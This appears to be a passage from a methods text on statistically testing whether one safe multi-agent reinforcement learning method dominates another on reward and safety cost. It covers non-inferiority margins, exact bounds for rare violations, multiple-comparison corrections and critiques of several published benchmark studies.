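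The margin must also be well below the benefit of the method that A is replacing. Suppose the established controller returns −40 and random driving returns −50. With a margin of 10, random driving would be on the border of "no worse". A margin of 2 requires a new method to keep at least 80% of the established controller's advantage over random driving.

A percentage margin makes sense only on a scale with a meaningful zero. With a return of −40, a 5% margin is 2 points wide. If the designer adds a constant 100 to every episode's return, the same controller scores 60 and the margin becomes 3, though the driving hasn't changed. A percentage margin on cost also fails when the baseline's average cost is zero, because the margin is then zero too, and no finite number of test drives can show that a method's cost is exactly zero. A safety margin should therefore be an absolute number, such as one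 extra crash per 1,000 drives.

When a percentage margin makes sense, it is calculated from the baseline's average, which is an estimate, so a test that treats the margin as exact ignores this uncertainty. For positive returns and a 5% margin, the experimenter can avoid the problem by calculating $A(s) - 0.95\,B(s)$ for each seed $s$ and testing whether the average is above zero.

Small tolerated losses also add up. If each new method is allowed to be 5% worse than the previous one, 40% of the original reward could be lost after ten methods, even though every paper reports that its method is no worse. Comparing each new method with the same baseline prevents this.

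If two methods are equally good, the earlier formula gives the number of pairs needed for a one-sided test at the 2.5% level, with the margin in place of the difference to detect. Halving the margin therefore requires about four times as many pairs.

### The joint test

The complete test for dominance on average has four steps:

1. Before training, fix both margins, the number of shared seeds, and the end point for each outcome.
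2. Train both methods on every seed and calculate the paired differences in reward and in cost.
3. Test non-inferiority on both outcomes, each at the 5% level. If either test fails, the study has not shown dominance.
4. Test superiority on both outcomes, each at the 2.5% level. If at least one test passes, A dominates B within the margins.

Step 3 runs both tests at the full 5% level without any correction. If A's reward is worse than B's by more than the margin, A passes the reward test by luck at most 5% of the time. A claim of dominance also requires A to pass the cost test, which can only make a false claim rarer. *Improved Efficiency for Cross-Arm Comparisons via Platform Designs* (2021), a paper on clinical trials, relies on the same argument for a test with several requirements.

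Step 4 is different because one success is enough. If A and B are equally good on both outcomes, A has two chances to look better by luck. If the outcomes are independent and each is tested at the 5% level, this would happen almost 10% of the time. Testing each at 2.5% keeps the total at 5% or less. The correction is unnecessary if the experimenter names in advance the one outcome on which A must be better. *Clinical research and methodology* (2024) also distinguishes trials in which every main outcome must be significant from trials in which one is enough. Its example of the second kind has five outcomes, so the 5% level is divided by five and each outcome is tested at 1%.

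Here is a made-up platoon study with 12 pairs of runs, a reward margin of 2, and a cost margin of 0.5 violations per 100 drives:

| | Average A − B | Standard error | Limit for non-inferiority | Limit for superiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −0.5 | 0.6 | −1.6, above −2: passes | −1.8, not above 0: fails |
| Violations per 100 drives | −1.2 | 0.4 | −0.5, below 0.5: passes | −0.3, below 0: passes |

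A dominates B within the margins, even though A's average reward is slightly lower than B's and the true loss could be about 1.6. Anyone who reports this as dominance should state the margins in the same sentence.

Showing superiority on one outcome doesn't replace step 3. *Optimal exact tests for multiple binary endpoints* (2016) analyzes a medical trial with two outcomes, closure of a blood vessel near the heart and low urine output. The new drug was clearly better on urine output (p = 0.0005), which is enough to claim superiority on at least one outcome. The p-value for closure was 0.34, so the new drug could be better, equal or worse at closing the vessel, and only a non-inferiority test could narrow this down.

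Requiring two non-inferiority tests to pass reduces power. If each has an 80% chance of passing and the outcomes are independent, both pass only 64% of the time. To raise the joint probability to 80%, each test needs a power of about 89%, which takes roughly 30% more runs.

*A Unified Approach to Simultaneous Testing of Superiority and Non-inferiority* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows that controlling the error separately in steps 3 and 4 is stricter than necessary, and gives one adjusted level for all the tests. For two uncorrelated outcomes and 20 degrees of freedom, this level is 0.044 if the margins equal one standard error and 0.031 if they equal three. The gain over 0.025 is therefore largest where the study is too small anyway, because with a margin of one standard error, a method exactly as good as its comparator would pass a single non-inferiority test only about a fifth of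 the time. The calculation also assumes two unpaired groups with normally distributed results, so most benchmark studies lose little by using the simpler procedure.

### A published template with a 5% margin

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report nearly everything the joint test needs. They set a reward margin of 5% of the baseline's average, test non-inferiority on reward and superiority on cost, and give 95% intervals for the paired differences. Because they name cost as the outcome that must differ, they don't have to split the 5% error rate between two superiority tests. Their study is a stress test in which higher cost counts as success, so a comparison of safety methods would test for lower cost instead.

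In all their 24 comparisons, both p-values are at or below 0.05, yet some of the intervals seem inconsistent with this. In one comparison, the baseline's reward is 536, so the margin is 26.8. The difference in reward is 8.8, with an interval from −30.6 to 48.2. The lower end of the interval is below −26.8, but the non-inferiority test passes with p = 0.033.

Both numbers are correct. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, while the test allows 5% on one side. The 90% interval, here about −21 to 39, matches the test. A paper that uses a one-sided test should report 90% intervals if it tests at the 5% level, or 95% intervals if it tests at 2.5%.

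At the 2.5% significance level, only 10 of the 24 comparisons would pass both tests. Those ten results depend on the assumption that the differences are normally distributed. The published intervals and p-values are consistent with five pairs per comparison, and with five pairs the smallest one-sided p-value an exact sign-flip test can produce is about 0.031, which is above the 2.5% level. To support a claim about training methods, each pair would also have to consist of two separately trained policies.

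### When the two outcomes disagree

A study can measure two outcomes from the same runs with very different precision. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that cooks with an unfamiliar partner in a kitchen game. The agent estimates what its partner is doing and interrupts its own activity when the partner's behaviour contradicts the estimate. Besides reward, the study measures the *belief-action gap rate*, the share of decisions in which the agent has judged its partner correctly but still chooses an action that doesn't complement the partner's work. The gap rate measures coordination rather than safety, but testing it together with reward raises the same statistical problem.

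They compared the full agent with a version that can't interrupt itself, using five seeds and three groups of partners with different preferences. The last column below applies a 5% reward margin, which is not part of their analysis, and requires a clear improvement in the gap rate:

| Kitchen and partner group | Difference in reward (95% interval) | Difference in gap rate (95% interval) | Passes on both? |
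|---|---|---|---|
| Open, logistics | +343 (75 to 601) | −0.26 (−0.35 to −0.16) | Yes |
| Open, cooking | +74 (−92 to 231) | −0.15 (−0.26 to −0.04) | No |
| Open, sourcing | +310 (42 to 566) | −0.21 (−0.31 to −0.11) | Yes |
| Ring, logistics | +98 (−131 to 322) | −0.13 (−0.23 to −0.03) | No |
| Ring, cooking | −33 (−165 to 102) | −0.05 (−0.14 to 0.04) | No |
| Ring, sourcing | +67 (−58 to 190) | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.03) | No |
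| Forced coordination, all groups | +2 (−5 to 9) | −0.05 (−0.13 to 0.03) | No |

The interval for the gap rate excludes zero in five of the seven settings, but the interval for reward does so in only two. In the three settings where only the gap rate clearly improves, average reward is also higher, but its interval includes a possible loss. For the cooking group in the open kitchen, that loss could be as large as 92, or 35% of the other version's reward, which is too wide a margin to justify. These are bootstrap intervals, which tend to be too narrow with so few seeds, so the evidence is weaker than it appears even in the two settings where both measures improve.

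A better gap rate also doesn't guarantee better teamwork. A fixed table, written before the experiment, determines which activities complement each other, regardless of the kitchen's layout or the moment in the game. An agent can improve its gap rate without delivering more meals.

In the same study, with the sourcing group in the ring kitchen, an agent with no model of its partner averaged 607 (standard deviation 582) and the full agent averaged 506 (standard deviation 161). The simpler agent had the higher average, but its results varied far more, so it probably did much worse in some games.

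### When violations are rare

A good controller's safety costs are mostly zeros, so the usual formulas for confidence intervals can fail. If a policy has no violations in the test, the standard deviation of its costs is zero, and Student's t gives an interval of zero width, as if the violation rate were known exactly.

The correct bound comes from asking how high the violation rate $p$ could be before a clean record became implausible. The chance of no violations in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper limit:

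$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation is good from about 30 trials upwards. The formula applies equally to episodes and to training runs:

| Trials, all without a violation | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

When estimating how often a training method produces an unsafe pair of followers, a thousand clean drives by one trained pair count as only one trial. If a laboratory trains three pairs and all are safe, up to 63% of future training runs could still be unsafe, at 95% confidence. Getting that limit below 5% takes 59 runs if all are safe, or 93 if one is unsafe.

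Pooling 1,000 violation-free drives from each of three policies would give an upper limit of 0.1% on the violation rate, but only if every training run produces the same rate, and three runs are too few to establish that.

"Safe" also needs a testable definition. If it means no violations in 1,000 test drives, then 59 safe runs show that fewer than 5% of future policies would fail that test, though a policy that crashes once in 10,000 drives would usually pass it.

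The bound provides a simple non-inferiority test for two trained policies. Suppose the margin is one extra violation per 1,000 drives. If policy A completes about 3,000 drives without a violation, its violation rate is probably below 0.1%. If it is, A can't be worse than policy B by more than the margin, whatever B's record is, because B's rate can't be below zero. If each policy completes only 1,000 drives without a violation, A's rate could still be 0.3% and B's zero, a difference larger than the margin.

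The same formula applies to claims that one policy wins on every seed. If A beats B on all three shared seeds, B could still win on up to 63% of future seeds.

### Proven and unproven methods

What remains to be tested depends on which of the two methods comes with a proof.

**Both methods are proven safe.** If two shields guarantee the same safety rule in the same model of the environment, both have zero violations, so they tie on safety by proof. A then dominates B if its reward is higher, and a single paired test of reward at the full 5% level is enough. This applies to contract shields and ordinary shields in the car platoon, where twenty seeds would settle which has the higher reward and counting violations could not. The tie requires equally strong guarantees, so it does not hold between a shield that only keeps the probability of a violation below a limit and one that rules violations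 out.

Suppose method A is proven safe and method B has only been tested. A's violation rate in the model is zero, so A is non-inferior on safety with any margin. If B has violated the rule even once in that environment, its rate is above zero, and A is strictly safer without any significance test. A then dominates if its reward is non-inferior. A single violation doesn't show how much safer A is, since B's rate could be one in a million.

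If B has no violations on record, A's advantage on safety is only possible, not shown. A can still dominate by earning more.

Dominating the proven method is much harder for the tested one. B must earn more reward, and the tests must also show that its violation rate is below the margin. For a single trained policy, this takes about $3/m_C$ drives without a violation, where $m_C$ is the margin as a rate per drive. For a training method, it takes dozens of training runs without a violation. The contract-shield experiment used only three seeds, so an unshielded method could not have dominated even with a perfect record. If an operator accepts no added risk, the margin is zero and no number of tests is enough.

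Brorholt and colleagues' ten-car platoon involves a trade-off, because the shielded followers have a safety guarantee but the best unshielded policy keeps shorter gaps. Comparing the two methods overall could give a different result, since many other unshielded policies ended training with far higher costs. But those costs include penalties for violations, so they don't show how the average distances compare.

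All of this applies inside the model. On real cars with weaker brakes than the model assumes, the proven method becomes a tested one.

**When neither method is proven safe**, which is the most common situation, the experimenter should run the full joint test with a defensible cost margin and one cost figure per training run. If most runs have no violations, the experimenter should count unsafe runs and use the exact bound instead of a t-test on average cost.

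The traffic experiment by Zheng and colleagues shows how much a dominance test can depend on the cost margin. SafeDiSTL's lead over MACPO in completed trips was almost nine standard errors, because results varied little across the six training seeds. MACPO did better on safety. Its time above the vehicle limit was zero to three decimal places, while SafeDiSTL's was 0.3% of MAPPO's, with a standard deviation of 0.4%.

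Since MACPO's cost is zero on every seed, each paired difference in cost equals SafeDiSTL's own value, and the published summary is enough for a test. The upper 95% confidence limit on the difference is about 0.6% of MAPPO's time above the vehicle limit. SafeDiSTL earns far more reward, so it dominates MACPO if the safety margin is 1%, but the study does not show dominance if the margin is 0.5%. The confidence limit is approximate because the six values can't fall below zero and mostly lie near it, so they are not normally distributed. Choosing a margin now, with the results known, would prove nothing. MACPO's six clean runs are still consistent with up to 39% of future runs exceeding the vehicle limit.

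### One method is safer, the other earns more

If policy A earns more reward and policy B is safer, each by more than its margin, then neither dominates, and more runs will only make this clearer. The paper should report both differences with their intervals and leave the choice to whoever bears the consequences. A combined score would hide the conflict, and researchers who choose its weights after seeing the results can make either policy win.

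The two differences do give the price at which an operator should be indifferent. Suppose A earns 5 more per drive but crashes in an additional 0.2% of drives. A is then worth choosing only if avoiding one crash is worth less than

$$\frac{\Delta_R}{\Delta_C} = \frac{5}{0.002} = 2{,}500$$

units of reward. This price is usually very uncertain because crashes are rare. If the interval for the added crash rate runs from 0.05% to 0.35%, the price could be anywhere from about 1,400 to 10,000, even with the reward difference known exactly.

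Many operators work with a fixed safety limit instead of a rate for trading reward against safety cost. They should choose the method with the highest reward among those that meet the limit. A method meets the limit only if the upper end of its cost interval, not just its average cost, is below it.

Some trade-offs come from the settings rather than the methods. Suppose method A earns more reward than method B but also has a higher cost. If A has an adjustable cost limit, researchers can retrain it with a stricter one. If A still earns more once its cost matches B's, the original trade-off only meant that the two methods had aimed at different levels of risk. Researchers can check this by training both methods at several limits and plotting reward against measured cost. If A's curve is above B's at every level of cost, A is the better method for any operator in that range. If the curves cross,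 the better method depends on how much risk the operator accepts.

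## Comparisons across many tasks and surveys of published practice

Researchers usually test a training method on several tasks before they recommend it. A claim that method A dominates method B can then mean either that A dominates B on every task or that A is better under a stated rule for combining the results across tasks, such as an average.

Dominance on every task is much harder to show. Suppose method A has to pass a non-inferiority test on each of ten independent tasks. If each test has 80% power, a method that is non-inferior on all ten will pass every test only 11% of the time. Raising this to 80% takes about twice as many training runs per task. Combining results across tasks requires fewer runs, but the same results can produce different winners under different combination rules, so researchers have to fix the rule in advance.

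### Putting returns on one scale

A plain average of returns gives the most weight to the task with the largest numbers. If returns are around −40 in a platoon task and around 500 in a traffic task, a 10% gain in the traffic task adds about 50 points, more than eliminating every penalty in the platoon task would add.

Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (MARL is multi-agent reinforcement learning), recommend rescaling the returns on each task to run from 0 to 1:

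$$\tilde{G}_t^a = \frac{G_t^a - \min(G_t)}{\max(G_t) - \min(G_t)}$$

Here $G_t^a$ is the return of method $a$ on task $t$, and the minimum and maximum are taken over all the methods in the comparison. This puts the tasks on one scale, but each method's score now depends on which other methods the researchers included. In a made-up example, A returns −40 in the platoon and 500 in traffic, and B returns −44 and 520. Adding a third method can put either of them ahead:

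| Third method | Its returns (platoon, traffic) | A's average score | B's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C, weak in the platoon | −84, 510 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| D, weak in traffic | −42, 300 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

C's poor result widens the platoon scale, so A's lead there shrinks to almost nothing while B's lead in traffic still counts in full. Fixed reference points avoid this problem. For example, random driving could score 0 and a named, established controller 1 on every task.

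Rescaling safety costs to a range of 0 to 1 hides whether a method meets the task's limit. Dividing each cost by that limit keeps this information, because any value above 1 violates the limit.

### The interquartile mean and its blind spot

With ten training runs on each of 14 tasks, every method has 140 rescaled scores. Following work on single-agent reinforcement learning by Agarwal and colleagues, Gorsane and colleagues recommend summarising them by the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to extreme results than the ordinary mean and varies less from study to study than the median. A single exceptional run, like the one that produced nearly all of the best average return in the cooking task, would have no effect on it.

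The interquartile mean ignores extreme results, which is a serious drawback for safety. Suppose A and B each have five runs on four tasks. A scores 0.8 in every run on three tasks and 0 in every run on the fourth, while B scores 0.75 everywhere. A's five zeros are the lowest quarter of its 20 scores, so the interquartile mean drops them. It is then 0.8 for A and 0.75 for B, which ranks A above B even though A fails completely on one task in four. The ordinary means are 0.6 for A and 0.75 for B, which reverses the ranking.

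The interquartile mean summarizes reward reasonably well but safety cost poorly. A comparison of safety methods should also report the result on the worst task and the share of unsafe runs on each task.

A *stratified bootstrap* gives an interval for the interquartile mean:

1. For each task, draw as many runs as there are, at random and with repeats allowed.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean of all the drawn scores.
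3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that covers the middle 95% of the results.

If the methods share training seeds, each draw should keep the two results for a seed together, so that the interval for the difference accounts for the pairing. "Stratified" means every draw contains all the tasks in their original proportions. The interval therefore describes how results might vary if someone retrained the methods on the same tasks, not on new ones.

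With few runs per task, the bootstrap underestimates the spread within each task, and adding tasks doesn't correct this. For an ordinary mean, the bootstrap standard error is about 18% too small with three runs per task and 11% too small with five, whether there are two tasks or fifty.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Comparing two equally good methods on ten independent tasks, with each task tested at the 5% level, will produce at least one significant difference about 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction tests each task at 0.5% instead. The *Holm correction* gives the same protection against false positives but misses fewer real differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one test fewer, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and counts that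 comparison and all later ones as not significant.

Here is an example with four tasks:

| Task | p-value | Holm threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 0.004 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Yes |
| Platoon | 0.015 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Yes |
| Traffic | 0.030 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | No, so stop |
| Transport | 0.200 | – | No |

Without a correction, three tasks would count as significant, and with Bonferroni only the warehouse would.

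The looser thresholds still keep the chance of a false positive on any task at or below 5%. Suppose the methods are equal on $k$ of the tasks. When Holm's procedure reaches the first of these tasks, at least $k$ comparisons remain, so the threshold is at most $0.05/k$. The chance that any of the $k$ tasks has a p-value below $0.05/k$ is at most 5%, even if the results on different tasks are related.

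The correction is needed when a researcher wants to say on which tasks A is better. It isn't needed to claim that A is better on every task, because A must then pass every test, as in the joint test of reward and safety.

### What 75 papers reported

Before proposing their protocol, Gorsane and colleagues surveyed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, published from 2016 to 2022 at conferences including NeurIPS, ICML, AAMAS and ICLR. They found no standard number of training runs, and most papers used few. A third of the papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty. More papers reported standard deviations towards the end of the period, which is an improvement, but standard deviations don't measure the uncertainty of the mean. Many papers also didn't report how often they tested their policies during training, or on how many episodes.

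Reported results for the same method varied widely between papers. QMIX, the most common method in the survey, had very different win rates on the same StarCraft battle. Different game versions and training lengths explained some of the variation, but papers that matched on both still reported different results. Retraining a baseline is therefore safer than copying its score from an earlier paper, because a comparison with a copied score may be measuring differences in code.

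The choice of tasks was equally loose. Many papers used a single benchmark, often the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, and reported results on only a few of its 23 maps. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the benchmark's original data, which contain five runs per method on 14 maps. Across all 14 maps, QMIX performs better than an older method, VDN. On a subset of two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a typical selection in the literature, the two perform equally well and VDN learns faster. There are 3,003 ways to pick six maps from 14, so an author who picks them after seeing the results has many chances to find a favourable set.

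Their main recommendations are:

- Ten training runs per method and task.
- Two million training steps for methods that can reuse old experience, and 20 million for those that can't.
- A final test of the best policy found during training, on 320 episodes.
- Rescaled returns, summarised by the interquartile mean with a stratified bootstrap interval.
- A compulsory set of tasks, chosen by the designers of each benchmark and not by the authors who use it.
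- The same computing budget for tuning every method, and publication of all raw results.

The compulsory set of tasks is probably the most valuable of these, because no statistical test can correct for maps that an author left out. The protocol needs some additions before it can support a claim about safety. Gorsane and colleagues argue that their tools suit cooperative tasks because there is only one return to track, but a safety benchmark also has a cost to track. Choosing the policy with the best return can favour a riskier one, so the selection rule should include the cost limit. For single tasks, they recommend a 95% interval over "independent evaluation runs", which could mean test episodes. Only an interval over the ten training runs supports a conclusion about the training method.

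The survey ends in 2022, so its proportions describe older practice. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) still cites it for the observation that researchers most often report return, reward and win rate. That paper and the other 2026 papers discussed below are examples of recent work rather than a sample of it, so they can't show how common their methods are.

### Sixty comparisons with five seeds each

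Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperating with Future Collaborators*, study teams in which some agents start earlier than others. The early agents gather evidence about which tasks are worth doing, and the later agents act on it. Their method, SPL, adds training signals for both roles. They added it to three standard algorithms in four environments under five schedules, for a total of 60 comparisons. They trained each method with five seeds and tested each policy on 200 episodes.

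SPL had a higher average task completion rate in all 60 comparisons, by 14.1 percentage points overall. Each training seed counts as one observation, and 57 of the 60 comparisons use the same seeds for both methods. In the other three, the seeds didn't match, so the researchers report no paired test. They kept these three in the Holm correction with a p-value of 1, which makes the correction for the other 57 slightly stricter than dropping them would.

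| Rule | Significant comparisons, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| No correction | 56 |
| Holm | 29 |
| Bonferroni | 22 |

The Bonferroni count is calculated from the published p-values. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value, 0.00000226, by 60 to give 0.00014, and the next, 0.00000356, by 59. The first comparison to fail has a p-value of 0.0020, which is above the threshold at that step of 0.05/31, or 0.0016.

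Qiao and colleagues point out that the 28 tested comparisons that are not significant after correction are not evidence that the methods are equal. They also acknowledge that they planned the analysis after the runs were complete, and that five pairs are too few to check whether the differences follow a normal distribution. All 29 significant results depend on assuming that they do, since an exact sign-flip test can't reach significance with five pairs. It would need at least 12 pairs to get below the first Holm threshold for 60 comparisons.

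The assumption that the differences are normally distributed is especially doubtful in the comparison with the smallest p-value. All five baseline policies in that comparison had exactly the same average over the 200 test episodes, so all the variation in the differences comes from SPL.

The evidence for an average improvement is much stronger than the count of 29 suggests. The mean gain over the 57 paired comparisons is 13.9 points. Based on the published intervals, the 95% interval for this mean would extend less than one point either way if errors in the comparisons were independent, and about six points if they were perfectly correlated. Both intervals are well above zero. The runs therefore firmly support the claim that SPL helps on average across these settings, but only partly support the claim that it helps in a particular one.

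Neither claim applies far beyond the four environments, which all have the same basic structure of early scouts and later workers. SPL also receives information during training about how likely each kind of task is to be worthwhile. A control with the same information but without SPL's way of using the scouts' evidence did 11.1 points worse, so the information alone doesn't explain the gain. The 60 comparisons don't include a separate safety cost.

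### Equal returns, different coordination

Cardei and colleagues ask whether methods with the same return coordinate in the same way. In their simulator, STAT, agents travel to tasks spread over a map. If two agents choose the same task, the nearer one gets it and the other idles for a step. The researchers trained up to nine methods in nine settings, with five seeds each, and compared every pair of methods within each setting.

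Of the 276 pairs of methods, 121 had average returns within 1% of each other. In 38 of these, one method forced its agents to idle at least twice as often as the other. Adding a penalty for such conflicts to the training reward cut one method's conflict rate by 22% but changed its task return by less than 0.4%, so measuring only return would have missed the improvement.

A low rate of conflict can also be a sign of poor performance. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, those trained with MAPPO were blocked in only 0.16% of their attempts to move forward, compared with 2.3% for those trained with IPPO. But the MAPPO team made 0.12 deliveries per episode, while the IPPO team made 2.7. A low rate of interference means little without a measure of work done, just as obeying a speed limit meant little for the simulated robots that had barely learned to move.

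The count of 38 is less reliable than it looks because it is based on averages, with no allowance for chance. In the smallest setting, DQN had more than twice as many conflicts per decision as IPPO (0.093 against 0.040) with almost equal returns, but the paper's own test found no significant difference in conflicts.

In seven of the nine settings, MAPPO and IPPO have identical returns and conflict rates to the last published digit, so 51 of the 276 pairs compare a result with itself or repeat another comparison. The results may match because every agent in STAT sees the whole situation, which removes the main difference between the two algorithms, or because of a copying error.

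The methods share seeds, but the results tables use Welch's unpaired test without a correction for multiple comparisons. They mark methods that are "not significantly different" from the best. With 100 tasks, all eight methods are either the best or marked this way, with returns from 5,900 to 6,144. With five seeds, that doesn't show that they perform equally. Cardei and colleagues do apply a Holm correction to their tests of how results change with the number of agents, number of tasks and map size, but separately within each block of comparisons.

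### Searching for failures

Random test episodes can miss failures that occur only in unusual starting situations. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) present DisQ, a faster way to find these failures. DisQ works for agents that estimate how much reward the team can still earn. Because all agents share the reward, their estimates should roughly agree. DisQ adds up the differences between the agents' estimates at the start of an episode and runs the episode only if the total is unusually large.

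In one task, a "speaker" tells a "listener" where to go. When the agents were trained separately, a search that combined DisQ with a genetic algorithm found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000.

The researchers repeated every search 25 times and treated each repetition as one observation of average reward. They report effect sizes as well as p-values and include unfavourable results. Adding DisQ to random testing lowered the failure rate from 5.0% to 3.4% in one setting with three agents, but made no practical difference in a game with a knight, a wizard and zombies.

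All 25 repetitions search for failures in the same trained team, so they show how reliably DisQ works on that team, not how well it would work if the team were retrained. The Holm correction is applied to each team separately. If all the search methods were equal, there would be a 56% chance of at least one false positive on a given measure across the 16 teams, although most of the reported p-values are small enough to remain significant under a stricter correction. The tests on failure counts are weaker because they pool individual episodes. A genetic algorithm builds new test cases from earlier ones, so its episodes are not independent, and those p-values are probably too small.

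For safety, the main limitation is that failure is defined as a reward in roughly the lowest 5% in random testing. Under shared training, in a task where two agents must cover landmarks without colliding, collisions occurred in 22.1% of failures and 15.9% of other episodes. Since the other episodes are about 19 times as common, roughly 93% of episodes with a collision did not count as failures. Gross and colleagues note that a direct test for unsafe events could replace the reward threshold.

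DisQ is useful for finding weaknesses in one team, but it would not compare two methods fairly, because each team's own estimates would determine which episodes it faces. A researcher could instead collect the difficult starting situations found for each method and run both methods on the combined set.

### The cost of large benchmarks

*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) reports the cost of a large benchmark, which bears on the objection that strict statistics would make such benchmarks unaffordable. Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms in 20 environments where agents have partly shared and partly opposed interests, using three kinds of reward and seven seeds. The whole study took 6,720 training runs and cost $10,500, or about $1.56 per run. With twenty seeds instead of seven, it would have cost about $30,000.

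These environments are abstract and need little compute, but one run takes about 20 hours on the race track where Tetteh and Fleming tested safe driving. Comparing two methods with 20 seeds on ten such tasks would take 11 months on a single machine.

Gorsane and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest pooling results across tasks. How well this works depends on the claim. For $T$ tasks with $n$ pairs of runs each, the variance of the average difference between two methods is

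$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{\tau^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_d^2}{T\,n}$$

where $\tau^2$ measures how much the true difference varies from task to task and $\sigma_d^2$ how much the paired differences vary within a task. The second term depends only on the total number of pairs. For a claim about the average over tasks of a certain kind, a fixed budget therefore goes furthest when it covers many tasks with a few runs each.

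A claim about particular tasks needs the opposite design. Suppose a laboratory can afford 120 pairs of runs:

| | 20 tasks, 6 pairs each | 6 tasks, 20 pairs each |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest p-value possible in a sign-flip test | 0.031 | 0.000002 |
| First Holm threshold | 0.0025 | 0.0083 |
| Highest plausible share of unsafe runs on a task, if none was unsafe | 39% | 14% |

With 20 tasks, the laboratory can estimate the average difference, but this test can't show that A is better on any single task, and the laboratory learns little about how often training produces an unsafe policy on each. With six tasks, it can test for a difference on each task and estimate how often training produces an unsafe policy there, but its claim covers only those six. A safety claim usually needs fewer tasks with more data on each, because a good average doesn't help an operator with one kind of vehicle if the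 policy is unsafe on the task that matches that vehicle.

Cost is therefore a good reason to claim less, but it doesn't justify claiming general dominance after training each method only three times. At Pant and Yu's price per run, training two methods on four tasks with 20 seeds would cost about $250. But a smaller set of tasks also makes it easier to pick favourable ones, so the tasks should be chosen before training, preferably by the benchmark's designers.
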